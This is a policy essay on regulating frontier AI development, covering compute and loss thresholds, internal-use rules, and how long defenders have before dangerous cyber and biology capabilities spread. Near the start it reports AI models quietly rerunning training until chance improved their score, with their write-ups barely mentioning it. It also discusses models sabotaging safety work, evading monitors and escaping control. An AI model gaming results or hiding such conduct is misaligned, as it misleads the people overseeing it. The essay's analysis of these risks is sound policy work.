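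Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups contained little or no mention of this.

Newer models had probably seen the human method during training but didn't fully reproduce its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. These models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea even when they didn't have to come up with it.

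This was a single task with a small budget, about 3 per cent of the chip-hours DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. Anthropic's staff were also using much stronger models than Fable 5 by November. But Epoch AI's result fits METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people decide what to try.

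The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up AI development. If AI did 90 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only ten times as fast. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. As long as progress depends on human judgement, rivals can also hire the people who have it.

### Followers have assistants too

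Other companies are also using AI for research. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Sol, given a brief prompt, chose the training settings and the chips, then ran the existing post-training script. So two or three companies might pull further ahead, rather than just one, and they would still make a usable chokepoint.

Followers outside that group can use open-weight assistants. *InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 research tasks drawn from real papers, compared Z.ai's open-weight GLM-4.5 with Claude 4 and GPT-5. The models could handle tasks that were mainly coding, but often failed at designing algorithms and making decisions over a long project. All three models are old now. Still, a follower doesn't need Anthropic's permission to automate much of its engineering, and in the early stages AI helps most with engineering.

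The faster AI assistants improve, the more a follower loses by having older ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic relied on ratings from its own models, so the exact share is doubtful. But if the trend is roughly right, a follower whose assistants were six months behind Anthropic's in August had tools like those Anthropic had in February, when Claude led almost none of the work.

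That follower should get the equivalent of August's tools about six months later. If AI gives research a single large boost and then levels off, followers will get the same boost later and the gap will stop growing. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, the same delay will leave them further behind each time. Cotra's simplest extrapolation of the second case leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Nobody can yet tell which case applies, because there is only about a year of faster progress to extrapolate from.

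Followers don't have to make every discovery themselves, either. Scher's estimates of catch-up progress, which include distillation, are several times higher than estimates of how fast the frontier's methods improve. The leaders can cut off some of this help by keeping models private, but they need revenue, which means selling access to models that rivals can study.

### A private lead and public rules

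If followers keep pace, a developer-focused regime will have the same limited reach as before, and defenders will have to prepare for more new capabilities in each month of the lag.

A growing private lead would strengthen the chokepoint. Regulators would have fewer companies to supervise and more time before a dangerous capability became available to download. With no rival close behind, the leaders could also delay new models more easily. In late November, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, 机器之心 reports.

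But much of the danger would then arise before release. A model that helps run a company's research could sabotage its safety work, or help design a successor that nobody there understands. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock-market listing that people "may lose visibility" into parts of its research as Claude takes over more of it (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anyone who stole the weights would also get a model that defenders had never been able to test.

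Rules that start at release don't cover the period when a developer is using a model only internally. California requires transparency reports only at release, and its reports on internal use exclude models below 10^26 FLOP, which included most of the Claude models released in 2026. The EU's duties apply to models on the EU market, and a model used only by its developer's staff may never reach that market.

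This is close to Howard's warning about insiders keeping the full models, but he expected licensing to cause it. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this without a licensing system, so declining to regulate developers wouldn't prevent it.

Even the companies can recognise an acceleration too late. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress, and the company said on 10 November that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Its public risk report in August had put the speed-up below twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic has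 also acknowledged that it identified a past acceleration only after it had happened.

A rule could instead take effect when a company starts using a model internally. Amodei's proposal to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one would work this way, but someone outside the company would have to know that the model existed. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators. Partway through METR's assessment, however, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, which suggests that voluntary access has limits. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report. Officials could read the redacted evidence without passing it to Anthropic's competitors, if they could keep it secure.

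## Should a threshold follow the frontier or stay fixed to a hazard?

A rule needs a threshold that determines which models it covers, whether it takes effect at training, internal use or release. A frontier-relative threshold would move as the leading models improve, while a fixed-hazard threshold would stay tied to a set level of danger. Most legislators have instead chosen a fixed number of computing operations, which tracks neither the leading models nor the level of danger.

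### Three thresholds over three years

Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have just become able to do something dangerous. The largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP, roughly where Sacks put the leading models in November 2026. Assume that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, and that the largest run grows fourfold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites fourfold growth as the low end of the historical range for the past decade.

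| Year | Fixed number | Fixed hazard: compute that produces the same danger | Frontier-relative: a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

The threshold that follows the frontier and the one that follows the hazard move apart by a factor of 24 every year, so after three years they differ by a factor of almost 14,000. By then a developer could reproduce the original danger with a run costing about $650,000 at the rents assumed earlier, and a fixed threshold would not cover that run. It would cover a growing number of models far from the frontier, because the largest run would be 640 times above it. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the hazard threshold would still have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 over the same three years.

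Individual developers can improve much faster than these averages. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. V4 Pro had come out about five months earlier. A threshold that started at V4 Pro's compute and fell at the sixfold rate would still have been more than 20 times too high to cover Magic's model. Matching a base model is easier than matching the finished product, so the result doesn't show that Magic could equal V4 Pro at, say, hacking.

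Compute is a poor basis for a frontier-relative test too. If Sacks is right about 10^27, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A test that follows the frontier has to compare what models can do. The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities this way, but it also presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

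### How many models would each threshold cover?

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would pass various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They started with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40 per cent of it would go to training released models before 2027 and 30 per cent from then on, and divided this training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

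| Threshold | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within tenfold of the largest run, new models that year | 31 (23–39) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows count every model released so far, so they can only rise. But the number of new models released each year also rises. The medians imply about 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. By contrast, a threshold that follows the largest run covers a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

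That steadiness is closer to an assumption than a finding. If developers always distribute their compute in the same pattern relative to the largest run, the number of models near the top hardly depends on how fast compute grows. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, which are less steady but never large. Kumar and Manning take some reassurance from their method reproducing these counts, but they fitted it to data from the same years.

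Kumar and Manning assumed growth of 4.1-fold a year, which is close to the recent growth in compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their assumption that 40 per cent of compute goes to training released models looks much too high for the leading developers. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took under 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and the share would be even lower if it included the chips that served customers. Kumar and Manning also expected more developers to train at the largest scale, and named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. But Inflection had already dropped out, and newer rivals such as Moonshot got close to the frontier with much smaller runs.

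Their historical data may also be wrong, because it relies on outside estimates for closed models. According to IT之家, McCandlish says outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. The median forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 is therefore probably too high, although nobody can count them while developers keep their figures secret.

A regulator shouldn't be reassured if fewer models cross a fixed threshold than Kumar and Manning expected, because the reason may be that developers now need less compute to build a dangerous model. A threshold tied to the hazard would then have to fall, and it would cover many more models. At the end of 2023, their database held 4 models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23, and it omits many of the smaller ones.

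### What each test gives up

A frontier-relative test lets a small staff concentrate on the few models most likely to do something nobody has seen before. Pour Demain recommends a staff of 160 for the EU, which would provide about eleven officials per model if the test covered 15 new models a year, but only about three if it covered 48.

When a threshold follows the frontier, a model can leave the rules without becoming any safer. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. By late August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers considered comparable. A rule that covered only models as good as the best of the previous three months would have dropped GLM-5.3 just as its weights became public. A one-year window would have covered GLM-5.3 and most other models that follow closely, at least on paper, since open-weight models usually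 trail by four to eight months. The length of the window therefore matters as much as the decision to follow the frontier. A tenfold margin in compute is narrower than it sounds, since Kimi K2.5 was trained with less than an eightieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

A moving threshold also makes it hard for a company to know whether the law will apply to it, since the answer depends on its rivals' secrets. Kumar and Manning describe a partial solution, in which the regulator fixes the threshold at the start of each quarter based on the largest model at that time.

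A fixed-hazard test keeps dangerous models covered, but the number of developers it covers keeps growing. In the worked example, it first covers companies that can spend $140 million on a training run, and within three years it covers anyone with $650,000, including university departments and small firms. No regulator could give all of them the scrutiny it gives OpenAI. Officials would either skim every safety report or choose a few developers to examine properly, and choosing a few would bring back a frontier-relative system without any law to define it.

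### Do better defences make old capabilities safe?

Supporters of a frontier-relative test can reply that an old capability stops being dangerous once defenders have something better. Pilz and colleagues think this could be true in cybersecurity, where defenders with a leading model might find flaws before attackers with a weaker one exploit them. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where attackers may keep the advantage even if defenders have a better model.

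Better defences make a hacking capability less dangerous only where someone has installed them. A hospital running old software gets no benefit from a fix it hasn't installed. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox but failed against Chrome, so it threatened Firefox users much more than Chrome users. Before dropping a hacking capability from the rules, officials could test whether models that have it still succeed against the systems people use. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to break into AISI's best-secured network, but few companies are that well protected.

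Biology is different because much of the defence is physical. A better model may help scientists design a vaccine or spot a suspicious DNA order, but people still have to run the trials, make the doses and persuade suppliers to screen their customers. People also can't patch the human body against a published method as they can patch software. If a model could guide a novice through an attack, it would remain about as dangerous for years, but a frontier-relative test would stop covering it simply because newer models had overtaken it. Pilz and colleagues want governments to watch for capabilities that heavily favour attackers and prepare ways to restrict them before they spread.

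The reply is strongest for the danger that a company loses control of its own models' research. Frontier models are the most likely to design a successor that nobody understands, and stronger models can help monitor weaker ones. A careless company behind the frontier could still lose control of a model that the leaders have learned to handle, but the leaders would at least have some warning of how it behaves.

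A threshold that follows the frontier therefore suits loss of control better than biological weapons, with hacking somewhere in between. A single threshold for all three will be unsuitable for at least one.

### Who can change the number?

The EU can adjust its threshold without passing a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 figure, or add benchmarks and other indicators, when progress in algorithms or hardware makes this necessary. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have at least three months to object.

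Kumar and Manning point out that the threshold can be raised or lowered. Under the Act, thresholds should reflect the state of the art, but that doesn't determine which way to move them. The Commission would have to raise the number to keep its workload steady as training runs grow, but lower it to keep covering the same danger as efficiency improves. Kumar and Manning worry about overloaded regulators and suggest either more staff and lighter duties for less risky models, or a narrower scope. Anthropic, by contrast, has asked American legislators to lower their threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, which would cover more models.

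Changing the number in a training-compute threshold would not make it cover the reasoning a model does while in use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) already described this reasoning as companies' alternative to larger pretraining runs.

California is slower, because its Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to legislators. If they adopted one in 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. At the sixfold rate, the original threshold of 10^26 operations would by then be equivalent to 2.8 × 10^24, which is less than Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5.

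Legislators could write automatic reductions of the threshold into the law, much as some countries adjust tax bands for inflation. But inflation is far easier to measure than the rate at which followers catch up, which Anson Ho puts at anywhere from twofold to 50-fold a year. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^26 would stand at 2.5 × 10^25 at the lower rate and 4 × 10^22 at the higher rate.

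### Testing models directly

Officials could avoid this conversion by scoring models directly on a capability index, such as the one Ho and colleagues built. A law could then cover every model above a set score or every model within a set distance of the top score.

Neither version would identify a particular hazard. Moonshot deliberately removed some hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it was still the strongest open-weight model in general use, so an official could learn little about the effect of the cuts from the general score. Tests for particular hazards come closer to identifying them, but are open to Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that developers would have a reason not to look.

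A low compute threshold can help if it is used only to determine which developers must run the tests. Someone outside the company would check the results, which would then determine the developer's remaining duties. Developers above the threshold could not avoid those duties by choosing not to test, and those with harmless models would only have to do the testing. Kumar and Manning accept compute as a first filter of this kind. The threshold would have to be far below 10^25 to include a developer as efficient as Magic, and it would still miss some dangerous models.

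### OpenAI's limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes measuring how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The measure is called loss, or log-perplexity:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. Better predictions give a lower L. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.70 is equivalent to a choice between two.

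OpenAI's models began producing important mathematical results at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

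They would have to agree quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that pace, a developer goes from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with almost three years at the old pace.

Better training methods weaken a compute threshold but not a loss limit. If Magic's base model predicts text as well as DeepSeek's, the same limit applies to both, even though one took fifty times as much compute. Outsiders can also measure loss themselves when a developer publishes the base model's weights.

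Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with three objections. The first is that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which let o3 outscore GPT-4.5 despite a weaker base model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, puts o3's loss at about 0.90 and GPT-4.5's at 0.876, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index.

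In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with equally good base models, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of the open-weight frontier. A cap on loss would therefore have slowed progress by half at most, and probably by less in practice, because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees little change in OpenAI's pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

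Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. The number can also differ between developers without any attempt to cheat. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage of code equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.90. If the other splits it into 130, its average is 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's danger zone.

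That problem is fairly simple to solve. Ivanov adjusted for it by using a measure that doesn't depend on how a model divides text, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build a test set for every developer. Deliberate cheating is harder to stop. They give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to text containing a Z, but it could be very good at everything else. An auditor would catch that immediately. To catch subtler tricks, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Neither OpenAI's essay on loss nor a later one by its chief executive and president names anyone to do this, according to The Rupture Brief's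 *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

The third objection is that a cap would push developers into heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". DeepSeek's fear that its models would learn to fool an AI grader partly supports this. But that is a reason to limit reinforcement learning as well, and Kaplan doesn't show that a cap on loss would be worse than no cap.

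Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep inventing better methods while they waited. If one of them broke the agreement, or a thief took the methods, a short burst of progress could undo years of restraint. The researchers still favour a loss limit, because a delay has value even if some of it is lost later, and they also want to restrict research on pretraining methods.

Companies behind the frontier make the problem worse. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped at 0.70, Moonshot and Z.ai would have no obligation to do so. If those two stayed four to eight months behind, they would reach the limit within the first year and could then pass it.

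Faisal explains that Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: general capability after all training, the model's ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures track danger better than loss does, but the last two are hard to measure. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, has wide uncertainty.

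Another approach needs no model threshold. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log everything its chips do and publish the share spent on making models more capable, perhaps every two weeks. Outside auditors would check the logs, and the disclosures would begin as part of the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires. Companies could then agree to cut that share, for instance from 66 per cent to 20. Dean and Larsen believe thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat. The scheme would cover private models and experiments that never reach any threshold, but only at companies large enough to audit in such detail.

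### Two tiers

The two kinds of threshold can work together if they carry different duties. The upper tier would follow the frontier, cover a handful of companies, and require full safety frameworks, outside evaluators and rules on internal use. The lower tier would cover any model that might reach a fixed level of hazard, whoever made it, and would require only a few tests before release. A developer whose model failed those tests would have to add safeguards, delay publication or keep the weights private.

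How long the lower tier stayed manageable would depend on the cost of testing. Ten runs of AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost less than $1,000 with the models AISI priced, so a regulator could afford to run that test on hundreds of models. Biology tests need specialists to design them and judge the answers, so they would become a bottleneck much sooner. Officials could reduce the load by no longer testing for a hazard once defences against it had improved enough, which is more likely to happen in hacking than in biology.

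The EU's law already has two tiers, but it separates them with the same compute threshold that has begun to fail. Moving Kimi K2.5 into the upper tier would give Moonshot a frontier developer's duties for a model well behind the leaders. If it stays in the lower tier, regulators have to rely on documentation rules that the Act largely waives for open-source models. A hazard test before publication would suit the model better than either tier.

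## How long does a developer-focused regime stay on target?

A law with well-chosen thresholds can still fail if defenders need more time than it gives them. Software companies can send out a fix within weeks, but replacing an encryption standard takes years, so the time defenders need has to be judged separately for each hazard.

Let W be the length of the preparation window, which closes when a capability becomes available outside the rules. Let D be the time people need to put a defence in place once they start, and s the delay before they start. The regime does its full work against that hazard if

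s + D ≤ W

Suppose W is six months. If defenders hear about the capability after one month and need four more, they finish with a month to spare. If they need a year instead of four months, attackers have seven months in which some targets are still exposed. Each new capability opens a new window, and four to eight months is a fair first guess for W because open-weight models usually trail the frontier by that long.

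### Adapting to spread

In 2023, Pilz and colleagues called this interval the "critical period" and suggested that governments make leading developers share information about their models during it. In 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that policy on misuse should be built around this period.

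Toner was answering a paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models. Toner shares their fear that AI could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, but thinks blocking access indefinitely would be futile and oppressive, because any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

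The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that they were enforceable only because weapons depend on a scarce material.

Many advocates of open models end the argument there, but Toner goes on to consider how to prepare, because the dangerous capability will still spread. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could use that time to train the operators of power grids and water systems, build the newest models into defensive software, screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. Toner presents these ideas as a sketch and says she isn't an expert in either field. In *Societal Adaptation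 to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already urged governments to prepare for spread as well as try to limit it. They argued that limits become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that limits obstruct good uses along with bad ones.

Toner sees two ways to widen the buffer. Modest restrictions can delay when a capability becomes widely available, which increases W. Better forecasts let defenders start sooner, and a good enough forecast lets them start before the model exists, which makes s negative. Toner thought one such warning had already come by 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

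Toner admits that the buffer may not be long enough. If several new dangers arrive within a few years of each other, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She also limits the argument to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would protect anyone against a loss of control, because societies have long experience of dangerous tools falling into the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than people.

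### The window for Mythos Preview

Hacking is the best test of this approach, because the dates are fairly clear and defenders started at once. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German news article. The company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 partners, mostly organisations that build or maintain important software.

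Sceptics suspected that Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities were overhyped, partly because OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5, which scored about as well on several tests, and no catastrophe followed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits (working attacks on known flaws), with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Some of the comparisons that had made the two models look equal used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

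The evidence on finding new flaws was weaker. In May, serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 262 per cent above their 2025 level, but the organisations were also spending far more on looking for them, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The window for building and carrying out attacks therefore matters most.

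The gap was still open at the end of July. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July, was far behind the best American models at building exploits. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed about a month later, roughly 143 days after Glasswing began, but researchers disagreed about whether it matched Mythos Preview.

The firmest end date is 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI found that model about as good as Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, and Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview. That date makes the window 211 days long. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper written after Mythos Preview appeared, cited an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind, which was almost exactly right.

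A developer-focused regime may still be on target for exploit building alone. AISI didn't test how well K3.1 Pro builds exploits, the skill in which Epoch AI found the big jump. Even by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored well below July's top American models on ExploitBench.

Either way, Mythos Preview's head start was shorter than one might have hoped. On the old trend, followers would have needed about seven months on top of their usual lag of four to seven months, and would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. They matched it on network attacks by November 2026.

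### What defenders fixed in 211 days

Companies that own their code found and fixed flaws quickly. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

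Patching was much slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but someone first had to reproduce it, judge how bad it was and write a report. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

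The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings on Anthropic's dashboard at the start of November, with 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, also doubts the quality of the findings. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports, and attackers are known to have used two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic.

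That last number proves little, since fixing a flaw before anyone exploits it is a success. KIberblick also objects that the public ledger covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out any flaws that Microsoft or Cisco quietly patched in their own products. But open-source patching is slow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a higher count of 629 confirmed patches, which is still only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects. At the average rate since April, maintainers would need more than four years to fix the rest, though some have probably issued patches that Anthropic hasn't noticed.

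Once a patch is written, users still have to install it. By convention, people who find a flaw keep it secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time. Two weeks to write a patch and 45 days to install it make about two months, well within the 90 days, but there were too many flaws to handle in that time. Anthropic plans to cut its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027. That will put pressure on slow maintainers, but it will also expose their users if the maintainers can't keep up.

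### Defences that take years

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The mistake was in the code, so the developers fixed it with an ordinary patch. When the weakness is in the mathematics of an encryption standard, patching one library isn't enough. Everyone who uses the standard has to switch to another, and both ends of each connection have to support the new one.

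The move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers shows how long this takes. NIST asked for candidate algorithms in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. In March 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to complete the change by 2035. Now that these standards are ready, a government could go much faster, but even at three times the pace of the British timetable, the change would take more than three years.

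Screening DNA orders is technically simpler. A supplier compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Some of the largest suppliers have done this voluntarily for years, but an attacker needs to find only one supplier that doesn't. President Biden ordered federal screening rules in October 2023. The first requirements were due to start 18 months later, in April 2025, and would have applied only to buyers using federal research money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules.

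| Defence | Time needed | Within a window of 211 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one flaw in well-maintained software | About two months, including installation | Yes |
| Patching the flaws AI has found in open-source projects | Years at the recent rate | No |
| Replacing an encryption standard | About ten years under the British plan of 2025 | No |
| Requiring suppliers to screen DNA orders | 18 months to a first, partial rule | No |

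Only the first of these defences fits in the time available, and companies can carry it out without a new law or a worldwide agreement. A regime that waits for a model to appear before starting on the others will always be late. Officials have to start based on a forecast, as Toner suggests, or accept a period of exposure.

That period may already have begun in biology, if SaferAI's limited evidence on GLM-5.2 is right. A government that waits for firmer evidence before requiring screening will still have the 18 months ahead of it.

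### When a wait uses up the lead

Amodei's outline would make covered companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December. If the leading companies made no progress during a 90-day wait while everyone else carried on, their lead over the best open-weight model would shrink to three days.

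The real cost would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with their older models. If the new model would make progress k times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days costs the company

w × (1 − 1/k)

days of progress at the faster pace. With a 90-day wait and a new model that speeds up progress by a quarter, the company loses 18 days. If the new model doubles the pace, it loses 45. Against a follower that keeps up with the leader's normal pace and doesn't wait, a 93-day lead would then survive five waits in the first case and two in the second.

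So the lead runs out when new models speed up research a lot, when they come often, and when followers advance without the leaders' help. The last condition only partly holds, because followers train on the leaders' outputs and copy their methods, so delaying the leaders would slow them too. The leaders also have private models that don't appear in Raschka's count, and followers lag by more than 93 days in hacking. On any of these figures, the leaders could wait once without losing their lead. Repeated waits are harder to justify unless Chinese developers accept them as well, because a company that hadn't waited might then be the first to build the next generation.

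The wait also doesn't lengthen the preparation window by itself, because it restricts how a company uses a new model in research but doesn't require the company to tell defenders about it. Ninety days would cover one full cycle of finding flaws, patching them and installing the patches if the company gave software makers the model on the first day. If it kept the model to itself, the time would help only the staff and evaluators who check whether the model is safe to use.

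### Duties that outlast spread

Some duties on developers, most clearly the duty to refuse dangerous requests, are useful only while outsiders lack the same capability. AISI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, so an attacker who wants help at the level of June's best closed model no longer has to get past Anthropic's safeguards. Limits on who may use a model lose their value in the same way, but they still delay people who test and repair software just as much. The Hacker News reports that in October Anthropic gave more vetted security teams access to models with reduced safeguards.

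A law could let these duties lapse for a particular skill once tests show that a downloadable model has it, but the duties should remain for other skills. For example, K3.1 Pro's skill at attacking weakly defended networks is no reason to relax safeguards on biology or on building exploits, where nobody has shown a comparable downloadable model.

Early warning holds up much better over time. The leading developers will probably reach the next dangerous capability first, even after the last one has spread, so requiring them to test for it and tell the government keeps s small each time. Pilz and colleagues propose that governments use these warnings to control the physical inputs to an attack, such as laboratory equipment. They add that some defences need legal permission as well as technology, for instance to let an AI system act on its own inside a sensitive network.

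Incident reports also remain useful as open-weight models spread. A developer's account of how a customer used its model in a break-in helps defenders against anyone trying the same method with an open-weight model. But the reports will cover a shrinking share of attacks, because nobody monitors the copies running on attackers' own machines. Officials should therefore not read a fall in reported incidents as a fall in attacks.

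Once anyone can download a model as good as Mythos Preview, a thief gains little by stealing Mythos Preview. But the same security measures also protect the company's newer models and training methods, and the theft of those would end the next window early.

### What could move the dates

Followers' precautions, such as Z.ai's two-week delay, can lengthen the window a little. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October, 12 days before releasing the weights. The model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks despite the cuts to its hacking skills that Constantin reported, and without them it might have done better than Mythos 5.

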